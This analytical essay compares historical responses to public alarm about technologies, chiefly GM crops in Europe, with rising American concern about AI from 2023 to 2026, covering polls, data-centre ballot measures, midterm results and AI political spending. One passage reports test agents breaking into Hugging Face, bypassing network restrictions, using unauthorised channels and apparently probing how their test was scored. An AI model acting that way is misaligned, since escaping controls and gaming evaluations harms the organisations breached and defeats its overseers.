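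Environment ministers met in Luxembourg in June 1999 and argued for 20 hours. France wanted a formal moratorium, but the ministers' own lawyers advised that they could not suspend the existing law, according to Hansard (1999). Instead, France and four other countries called on the Commission to draft full rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients, and declared that they would have new authorisations suspended until the EU adopted those rules. Seven others promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach". Both statements, in *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), mention the need to restore public trust, which is good evidence that ministers were considering public opinion. Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOs* (1999) reported that Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, admitted the result was a de facto moratorium, although ministers could not legally call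 it that. GM products already on the market remained on sale.

The five countries could not have held up approvals alone. When ministers reached no decision within three months, the law required the Commission, the EU's executive, to approve the product itself, as it had done with the maize that Austria banned. The moratorium lasted because the Commission stopped approving products this way after 1999, not wanting to override several governments on an issue that had upset so many voters.

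The EU's moratorium on new GM approvals ended once the promised rules were in place. From April 2004 companies had to label food in which more than 0.9 per cent of any ingredient was GM, and in May the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn after ministers had again failed to agree on it. But few supermarkets wanted to stock food with the new label.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had by then complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its panel ruled in September 2006 that, despite the EU's denials, a general moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay. The panel also found undue delay for 24 of 27 individual products and ruled that national bans lacked proper risk assessments (WTO, 2006). It rejected the complainants' other claims and did not examine whether GM food was safe.

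The ruling did little to open European fields. In 2009 EU farmers grew about 95,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with 134 million hectares worldwide. Since 2015 an EU law has let each country ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as land use, and 17 of the 28 members promptly did so. European farmers still fed their animals millions of tonnes of imported GM soya a year, and meat and milk from those animals need no GM label. This is partial displacement, since cultivation moved to the Americas while Europeans kept eating food produced with GM crops.

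### Testing the explanations against the American case

European shoppers got little from the first GM crops, which mostly made weeds and insects easier for farmers to control. Gaskell called usefulness a precondition for support. In the 1999 survey, Europeans who opposed GM food were mostly willing to accept medicines made with modified bacteria. Answers to a 2010 question about apples only partly support him, because people evidently cared about naturalness as well as benefits. When interviewers explained that gene transfer could protect apples from disease and so reduce pesticide use, 55 per cent backed it if the gene came from another apple, but only 33 per cent if it came from an unrelated species.

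Comparing farmers helps more than comparing shoppers to explain why only Europe turned against GM crops, because American shoppers gained no more from them than European shoppers did. American growers planted the new soybeans as soon as they could and quickly became a lobby for them. Most European farmers had never tried a GM crop, Europe grew little soya, and some farmers saw the technology as a threat to small farms. In January 1998 members of a French small farmers' union, led by José Bové, broke into a storehouse and spoiled a stock of GM maize seed.

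Trust in regulators differed more clearly. In 2000 American campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals, in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested people who thought StarLink had given them an allergic reaction, and found no evidence that it had. Europeans might have seen the affair as another BSE, but Americans treated it as a scandal about one maize, and their farmers planted more GM crops the following year.

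BSE explains less about differences within Europe. Britain had by far the most infected cattle, but its government opposed the moratorium and its public remained among the less hostile. Austria, which found no BSE case until 2001, already had the lowest support in 1996. A general loss of faith in food authorities fits the evidence better, because other countries had scandals of their own. Weeks before the ministers met, Belgium had pulled chicken and eggs from shops because of contamination with dioxin, a toxic chemical.

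Campaigners succeeded in both places when they could put pressure on a few dominant buyers. A handful of chains sold most of Britain's groceries, so each had reason to fear being the last to stock GM food. In the United States, many more companies shared the grocery market, and without labels shoppers had no way to boycott modified soya. But a few companies bought most of the potatoes that Americans ate as chips and fries. After McDonald's and other large buyers turned away from GM potatoes around 2000, Monsanto took its variety off the market. American consumers had not become more hostile to GM food, which suggests that the structure of the market mattered a great deal.

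European campaigners also brought together environmentalists, consumer groups, churches and small farmers, and they had allies in government. By June 1999 the environment ministers of Germany, France and Italy were Green politicians. American campaigners had the support of similar environmental and consumer groups, but the main farm organisations opposed them and neither major party took up their cause.

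Opponents had more power to block GM products in the EU than in the United States. In the EU, a few governments could hold up a product for every member state. In the United States, federal agencies made the decisions under existing laws, and no state could stop an approval. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration had treated most GM foods much like any other food. Vermont required labels from July 2016, but within a month Congress overrode its law with a weaker national one.

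Americans were less opposed to GM crops than Europeans were, but the difference was too small to explain the gap in policy. In 1999 Gallup found that 51 per cent of Americans supported biotechnology in farming and food while 41 per cent opposed it. *Seeds, food and trade wars*, a comparison of American and European polls, concludes that the trade dispute owed more to organised interests than to public opinion. By 2014, 57 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that GM food was generally unsafe, and more than 90 per cent of the country's soya was GM. Public suspicion changed very little because it came after the crop was established and people had no veto or label through which to act on it.

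### What the alarm did for safety research

The European Commission had paid for research on GM safety since the 1980s, so the alarm of the late 1990s did not start this work. The table shows how the effort grew. The earlier figures come from Biofortified's *15 years, 81 projects, 400 teams and €70 million* (2010) and the later ones from the European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010).

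| | 1985–2000 | 2001–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 81 | 50 |
| Research groups | over 400 | over 400 |
| EU funding | about €70m | about €200m |
| Average per year | about €5m | about €20m |

Yearly spending rose about fourfold, though the EU's whole research budget was also growing. The Commission wrote that it had launched many of the later projects mainly to address public concerns. Researchers studied whether genes spread from modified lettuce to its wild relatives, whether insect-resistant crops harmed bees, and whether modified genes could pass to bacteria in the human gut. But the €200 million overstates the spending on safety, because nine of the 50 projects dealt mainly with new breeding tools or with products such as biofuels, rubber and vaccines, and others aimed to develop better crops.

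The European Commission concluded from more than 130 projects over 25 years that GM organisms are "not per se more risky" than conventional plant breeding. This conclusion is about the technique, so a particular GM plant could still be dangerous, as could a conventionally bred one.

In Britain, companies agreed in 1999 not to grow GM crops commercially while the government ran trials on more than 200 fields. Researchers split each field between a weedkiller-tolerant GM crop and its ordinary equivalent, then counted weeds, seeds and insects. In 2003 they reported fewer weeds and butterflies in the GM beet and oilseed rape but more in the GM maize. The differences came from the weedkillers each crop allowed farmers to use, not from the altered genes. The government then rejected the beet and rape and approved the maize with conditions, but the maize's maker soon gave up on selling it.

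Opposition also obstructed research. Activists destroyed trial plots, often at night, to make experiments more expensive. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because companies saw no market for the results. One later British wheat trial needed £180,000 of extra security. Public alarm brought money for safety research but made it harder to study how the plants behaved outdoors.

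The findings hardly moved European opinion. Support rose in several countries between 1999 and 2002, after the first programme's results came out, but had fallen by 2005. In 2010 only 27 per cent of people in the EU supported GM food and 57 per cent did not, and worry about safety was the strongest predictor of opposition. The Commission had funded a website to explain the evidence, but it attracted only about 250,000 visitors in just over two years, a tiny fraction of the EU's population. An analysis of the 1999 survey suggested that teaching people the science might reduce support, and that support depended more on trust in government.

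The evidence did not persuade governments to lift their bans either. In 1999 the EU's scientific committee found no new evidence to justify Austria's ban, but the Commission was unlikely to take Austria to court soon, according to Mann (1999). When the Commission proposed lifting the national bans in June 2005, ministers voted to keep them (Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the European Union, *Environment Council*, 2005). Governments have been more willing to relax rules for newer techniques. England passed a law in 2023 to loosen the rules on gene-edited crops, which don't have to contain genes from other species, and EU negotiators provisionally agreed on similar changes in December 2025.

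### Lessons for AI from a campaign that misjudged the risk

In 2023 Harrison, who also wrote the wider survey of past protests, studied the GM campaign separately to learn whether protest could bring about a pause in American AI development within about five years. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and another ten on social movement research, and he surveyed six expert historians. He says he is less sure of the lessons for AI than of the history.

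He concluded from the GM case that an AI pause was possible but unlikely soon. He counted public worry about AI and the attention that small protests had received among the encouraging signs. He found no protest against GM crops in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people, so a movement may not need huge crowds. The main obstacle was a lack of politicians in power who wanted a pause. He also thought a consumer boycott would be less effective against AI, because people use it in so many ways, often for free, and because developers were not building models for short-term profit.

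His most original point is that "trigger events" such as Dolly and BSE made people more receptive to warnings about GM food, even though they revealed nothing about its safety. An event such as a strike by safety researchers or a system passing some symbolic test could therefore turn the public against AI without being a warning shot.

Two parts of his argument are weaker than the rest. He wrote that opposition was especially strong before 1996 in the five countries that later blocked approvals. The Eurobarometer figures clearly support that only for Denmark, since about half of Greeks and Italians with an opinion favoured GM food in 1996. He also doubted that AI companies were lobbying on the scale of the biotechnology industry, which spent over $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. But by 2026 a single group, Leading the Future, had launched with more than $100 million.

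He advised AI protesters to talk less about probabilities of extinction and more about injustice, and to blame companies for it. Campaigners had attacked Monsanto in much the same way. He also suggested an alliance with artists whose work AI companies had used, and warned against sabotaging the supply of computer chips. But such advice would work equally well for a cause that was mistaken about the facts.

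One reader made a similar objection, pointing out that most plant scientists regard Europe's restrictions as an error. Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated GM crops and said he should perhaps have stated the scientific consensus on their safety. In 2016 the US National Academies compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food for 20 years, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten much less. They found no sign that GM food had caused illness. Opponents had a stronger case on other issues, including weedkiller use, corporate control of seeds and shoppers' right to know what they were buying. But the biggest reason Europeans turned against GM food was fear for their own safety, which appears to have been unfounded.

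The mistake also did harm outside Europe. In 2002, with millions of its people short of food, Zambia refused American maize because some of it was GM. Its government cited health risks and also feared for its farm exports to Europe.

The GM case does not show that fears about AI are equally mistaken. Many AI researchers share those fears, whereas most of the scientists who knew GM crops best did not think them especially dangerous. But AI experts disagree among themselves, and the size of a protest does not show which of them are right. European governments paid for 25 years of research into whether fears about GM crops were justified, then largely left the bans in place when the results were reassuring.

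## Public concern about AI, 2023 to December 2026

Concern about AI rose sharply among Americans in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and again between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. By late 2026 most Americans wanted AI development to slow down. But few of them named AI as the issue that decided their vote, and marches about the risk of extinction from AI drew a few hundred people at most. Opposition was strongest against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Most of the reasons people gave for opposing them had little to do with AI safety.

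### The first wave and the retreat

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four months later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major laboratory paused. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible.

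The share of Americans who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, according to Pew Research Center surveys. The December figure was about the same as a year earlier.

Governments responded quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. A few days later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute.

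Governments then retreated. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. At the AI summit in Paris the next month, Vice-President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. The two countries later removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names, but both institutes survived, much as Peters and Hogwood would have predicted.

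Public concern about AI held steady, with Pew's figure at 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. Downs's cycle describes attention rather than attitude, so people may well have thought about AI less often in those years, but they did not become more comfortable with it.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the calls to slow down

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, for instance by writing and running programs.) According to Yeni Şafak, the agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more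 than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

Some of the loudest warnings then came from inside the industry. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he thought AI might be on course to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who stayed at the company, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

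An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, helped put the speed of AI development in the news. In the essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment. By then OpenAI had paused some of its training. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

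The main state laws on frontier AI predate this second wave. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, and it takes effect in January 2027. The Hugging Face break-in came too late to have caused either law, but it gave their supporters an example of the kind of incident they had in mind.

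The federal government responded with a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Trump continued to oppose slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Congress had done little, and the House of Representatives was in recess until after the November elections. With the accord, the president and the companies could respond to public concern without binding themselves, much as members of Congress had done with the nuclear freeze resolution.

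### How far American opinion moved

Pollsters word their questions differently, so comparing polls from different organisations can suggest a trend where none exists. The best evidence comes from pollsters who repeat a question. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults and found that several answers had worsened since the previous April, as Birnbaum reported in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*. Quinnipiac repeated one of those questions in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Reuters/Ipsos has been asking a similar question since March 2026, most recently in an online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September.

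| Question, in brief | Pollster | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited? | Pew | 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) |
| Will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? | Quinnipiac | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Will AI reduce job opportunities? | Quinnipiac | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |
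| Is AI having a negative impact on society? | Reuters/Ipsos | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |

The clear rise in Quinnipiac's figures came before the Hugging Face break-in. Over the following six months, which included the break-in, the resignation and Amodei's essay, the share expecting more harm than good from AI did not rise. The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose three points between August and September to its highest level yet, but each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the increase may be due to chance.

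Quinnipiac's question is about daily life, so someone could become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their answer. But fear of losing control of AI, the fear most closely related to AI safety, also hardly changed. About 62 per cent of Americans had this fear in August 2025, and about the same share did in October 2026. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll from 18 to 21 September, describes a fast increase in concern.

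The break-in therefore looks like a weak warning shot in its effect on public attitudes. This may be because many people already agreed, as with *The Day After*. Someone who already feared losing control of AI had no reason to change their answer when a group of agents got out. News of the danger did reach people, since 69 per cent told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

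AI also ranks high among Americans' fears when a pollster reads out a list. Chapman University's yearly survey of Americans' fears first included questions specifically about AI in April 2026. Of 1,221 adults, 51.9 per cent were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process. This fear ranked third, behind corrupt officials (61.1 per cent) and a new world war (58 per cent). Harm to the economy from AI came seventh, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Fear of political harm was more common among people who never used AI (55 per cent) than among those who used it every week (46 per cent). Because the questions were new, the ranking does not show whether these fears had grown.

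### Slower, but ahead of China

American support for stopping AI development depends heavily on how pollsters describe the stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults YouGov surveyed from 16 to 18 September wanted to stop AI completely. But in Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 per cent thought American companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 per cent preferred to slow down. The two results are compatible because Quinnipiac's halt covered only powerful systems and had a condition for ending it. Campaigners for a moratorium would probably get more support by asking for the kind of halt Quinnipiac described.

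Support for slowing down is broader but also varies. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought a slowdown would be good, 13 per cent thought it would be bad, and about a third were unsure or gave no answer. Between 24 and 28 September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. According to Boston 25 News, 64 per cent thought it was too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow.

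Americans also want their country to stay ahead in AI. CBS found that most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, even though they wanted development to slow down. When Reuters/Ipsos asked which mattered more, 73 per cent chose safe and responsible development and 23 per cent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. As with nuclear testing in the 1950s, an agreement that also bound the other side, here China, could satisfy both wishes, but none of these polls seems to have included that option.

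Most people worry that AI could threaten human survival, and more people worry about misuse of AI than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 38 per cent were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. AI safety work covers both dangers, but testing whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks is closer to most people's main worry than alignment research is.

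In the same poll, 86 per cent supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if it slowed them down, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust could weaken warnings from people like Amodei, since they run the companies they are warning about. Even a large majority does not guarantee a law, as the nuclear freeze campaign showed.

Concern is higher among Democrats, but AI has not divided the parties as vaccines have. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In a YouGov poll, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans said AI's risks were very serious. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI. A politician from either party could still win over these voters, although so far neither party has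 risked much by ignoring them.

### The revolt against data centres

Data centres are more visible to the public than the training of frontier models, since many people can see one being built near their homes. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 65 per cent of Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults that asked a similar question and also found 65 per cent opposed, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans.

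The same researchers asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed a data centre. The most common reason was the environment (28 per cent), followed by noise and other effects on the quality of life (15 per cent), general distrust of AI and its makers (13 per cent), and the cost of electricity and water (10 per cent). At least one respondent who distrusted AI wanted it "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, but most people who opposed a data centre did not mention AI's dangers.

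Those answers may understate AI's role. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works. When he said the centres powered services such as satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services already seemed to work fine. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings, but he did not think their worries about water and bills were irrational. Mills (2026) reported both men's views in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

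On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, people in ten states voted on local measures about data centres. Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, counted 41 measures, and the side opposed to development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of data centres and other projects. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

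Other counts differ, but all show a lopsided result. The news service Stateline, using another tracker, reported on election night that 33 restrictions had passed or were leading and about a dozen were undecided, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, at the campaigning news outlet More Perfect Union, counted 47 measures but gave conflicting totals for how many had passed.

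The victories were also small and local. Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on all the measures, 77 per cent of them for restrictions, whereas more than 100 million Americans voted in each of the previous two midterm elections. Just over half of Ballotpedia's 41 measures were in Ohio. The measures ranged from outright bans to zoning rules (Cato Institute, *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, 2026). Such measures tend to reach the ballot in places where a project has already angered people, so the results do not represent the whole country.

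Investors still took the backlash seriously. The investment bank Goldman Sachs told clients to expect short moratoriums on data centres that might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American capacity, according to International Business Times Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. A company that cannot build in one town will probably try another state or country. Shortly after the election, Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. Turning down a data centre may delay some AI development a little, but it does not fund safety research or require companies to test their models.

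### Whether AI moved votes

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms and took the governorships of Texas and Georgia, which Republicans had held for decades. Reports on how much AI contributed rely on polls that seem to contradict each other:

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
| NBC News exit poll | How much data centres mattered to their vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
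| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% chose AI, the lowest of all the options |

The gap comes largely from how the questions were asked. A voter who can name only one issue will usually pick the cost of living or the state of democracy. The exit poll asked voters to rate data centres separately, and people can call any number of issues crucial. Some reports describe the question as covering AI as well as data centres, which would raise the figure further. Questions that make people choose measure salience better, because they compare AI with voters' other concerns. On those questions, 1 to 3 per cent of respondents chose AI, about as low as for nuclear testing in the 1950s.

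Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that these low numbers are misleading. Hardly anyone would have named data centres in 2024, so 3 per cent is a real increase. Many people who named the cost of living may also have had their electricity bills in mind. Both points are reasonable, but if the second is right, concern about data centres is partly an older grievance about prices rather than a sign of concern about AI.

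Politicians with a record of supporting AI lost seats in the 2026 midterms. *Newsweek* had scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that boosters made up 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats, and two of the five defeated Republican senators.

Party could explain this result entirely. Voters were removing Republicans from office that year, and Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on the data-centre part of the scorecard, while Democrats averaged 1.97. The defeated Republicans would therefore include many boosters even if no voter had thought about AI. *Newsweek* did not compare boosters with other Republicans defending equally marginal seats, which would be necessary to find an effect of AI. The parties' averages were close on safety and the other three parts of the scorecard.

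The August survey of 1,000 adults is a better test, because the researchers could compare people within the same party. Opponents of data centres favoured the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 per cent to 25. Opposition was still associated with support for the Democrat after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. Even so, the issue may not have won votes for Democrats. President Trump praised data centres loudly all year, so people who had turned against him for other reasons may have turned against data centres as well. The survey also measured voting intentions in August, not actual votes.

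Candidates' results cast more doubt on the idea that AI decided the election. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general-election advertising about data centres, nearly all of it hostile. Yet Democrats who featured the issue in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not, according to Reason. That comparison is also rough, because candidates in difficult races may have been more willing to try the message, and many Republicans had adopted the same position by then.

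In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott and Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate, turned against data centres during the campaign, and both lost. Nazzaro and Frazin note in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Abbott's opponent called his pause on new permits a pause "in name only". Voters may have doubted that he meant it, or simply voted against his party. CBS News (2026) attributes the Republicans' losses mainly to the economy, the issue that had helped Trump win in 2024.

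AI as an issue may have decided some close elections, especially in places with many new data centres. There is no good evidence that it changed many votes nationally, or that fear of losing control of AI changed any votes.

### What the political committees bought

Two networks of political committees together spent more than $110 million on AI in the midterms. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and received at least $20 million from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without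 its help.

Both groups largely stayed out of close races in the general election. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the news website The Intercept. That analysis, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), connects the committees' change of tactics to a backlash from both parties.

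Leading the Future did spend heavily on one competitive race, and its candidate lost. The network spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI committees lost. That is hard to reconcile with Leading the Future's overall record unless Stan's count excludes safe seats.

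Supporters of AI safety also lost an expensive race. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes him as a victim of the technology industry's money. But according to NDTV Profit, Public First spent $15 million supporting him, while Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. The safety side spent more but did not persuade enough voters, in a district where the candidates' positions on AI had received a great deal of attention.

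Public First could still claim two useful winners in the House, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each helped write one of the country's main state laws on AI. They know the subject and will stay interested in it after the news coverage fades, which may matter more for safety legislation than the number of seats the committee won.

Politicians in both parties took the midterm results as a reason to be tougher on AI companies. *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that on 11 November Josh Hawley of Missouri became the most senior Republican to back a national moratorium on data centres. Democrats were expected to start with hearings and investigations rather than new laws, and Trump could veto any bill they passed. Companies changed their public relations first. OpenAI reportedly planned to call data centres "AI compute campuses".

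### Marches about extinction

Protests about the most extreme risks of AI have stayed small. In San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, they have typically drawn dozens of people. The British branch of Pause AI, a campaign group that wants a halt to frontier AI development, has drawn larger crowds. More than 300 people joined its march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in February 2026, and hundreds joined another in November.

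Turnout had not obviously grown in the months between the marches, despite the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from industry insiders. Yeni Şafak's reporter met marchers who wanted an immediate moratorium and feared human extinction. One of them admitted that this sounded "very crazy". The largest marches for the nuclear freeze and for climate action were more than a thousand times bigger.

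A movement can succeed without huge crowds, as Harrison found with GM crops, but Pause AI lacks the allies in government that the campaigners against GM crops had. Opponents of data centres have been more successful, partly because a town council can grant what they ask for and their supporters need only turn up to vote.

### Whether the change is global

Most of the evidence for a change in attitude comes from the United States. In a 25-country Pew survey conducted in early 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only Italy had a figure as high. The median across the 25 countries was 34 per cent, and South Korea's figure was 16 per cent.

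Public opinion appears more favourable in China, the other leading developer of frontier AI. In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of respondents in China agreed that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 per cent in the United States. Since 2022, agreement had risen by ten points in both France and Germany and by four in the United States, even though Pew found Americans growing more worried about AI over the same period. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Some respondents there may also have been reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

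Newer evidence from outside the United States is scarce. In an online survey of 1,800 adults in Russia from 3 to 6 November 2026, 18 per cent thought fears of AI slipping out of human control were definitely justified, 41 per cent thought them somewhat justified and 31 per cent thought them exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). The combined 59 per cent who thought them justified is close to the American figure of about 62 per cent, although the questions differed.

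Older Russians were the most worried, with 68 per cent of people over 60 calling the fears justified, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. In the United States, AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. Many Russians evidently fear losing control of AI too, but a single survey cannot show whether that fear has grown. The survey also does not measure opinion in China, whose government any agreement to slow frontier AI would most need to include.

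## When public concern leads to action, and whether AI meets the conditions

Governments have taken from a few days to more than nine years to act on public alarm about a technology or a disease. The first table compares the circumstances of ten cases. "Not needed" marks cases where the response was mainly research or repairs, so nobody had to replace a product.

| Case | Trigger | Identifiable victims | Cheap substitute | Rivalry between states | Organised group |
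|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | Satellite launch, 1957 | None | Not needed | Yes | Scientists and supporters of school funding |
| Test ban | Castle Bravo, 1954 | Fishermen and islanders | Underground tests | Yes | SANE and others |
| Nuclear freeze | NATO missile decision, 1979 | None | None | Yes | Mass movement |
| Ozone | Scientific paper, 1974 | None | Yes, for sprays | Only over trade | Environmental groups |
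| Climate | Hot summer and Senate testimony, 1988 | Hard to trace | Not until the 2010s | Yes, over costs | Environmental groups |
| Three Mile Island | Reactor accident, 1979 | None confirmed | Not needed | No | The industry itself |
| Germany after Fukushima | Reactor accident, 2011 | Only in Japan | Coal, at a cost in lives | No | Greens |
| AIDS | First cases, 1981 | Patients | Not needed | No | Patients and their allies |
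| COVID-19 | Outbreak, 2020 | Almost everyone at risk | Not needed | Some, over vaccine supplies | Few |
| GM crops in Europe | Soya imports after BSE, 1996 | None | Ordinary crops | Only over trade | Broad coalition |

The second table compares the results. Laws, official orders, budgets and signed treaties all count as binding measures.

| Case | First binding measure | Time from trigger | Effect on research | How long the response lasted |
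|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | Founding of ARPA | 4 months | Federal R&D doubled in four years, mostly for defence | R&D peaked as a share of GDP in 1965 |
| Test ban | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 9 years | More study of fallout, some of it by campaigners | Treaty still in force, but the movement soon shrank |
| Nuclear freeze | INF Treaty | 8 years | None obvious | Until the United States withdrew in 2019 |
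| Ozone | American ban on most CFC sprays | 4 years | Work on substitutes rose and fell with the threat of rules | Controls still in force |
| Climate | Kyoto Protocol | 9 years | American programme of over $1bn a year | The United States rejected the treaty in 2001 |
| Three Mile Island | Shutdown of similar reactors | Weeks | Regulator's budget passed $200m a year, then halved | Peer inspections continue |
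| Germany after Fukushima | Temporary closure of the oldest reactors | Days | Safety tests across the EU | Last reactors closed in 2023 |
| AIDS | First extra research money | 2 years | NIH spending rose from $3m in 1982 to $741m in 1990 | Decades |
| COVID-19 | Emergency orders and spending | Weeks | Vaccine in 11 months | About two years |
| GM crops in Europe | Austrian and Luxembourg bans | Months | EU spending rose about fourfold | Many bans remain |

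Every response followed an event that can be dated, but the event did not have to be a disaster or even reveal a new danger. A theoretical paper started the alarm over ozone, and the response to GM crops followed BSE, which had nothing to do with them. Most responses also relied on something that already existed, such as a stalled education bill, a reactor regulator, a Green party or decades of work on mRNA.

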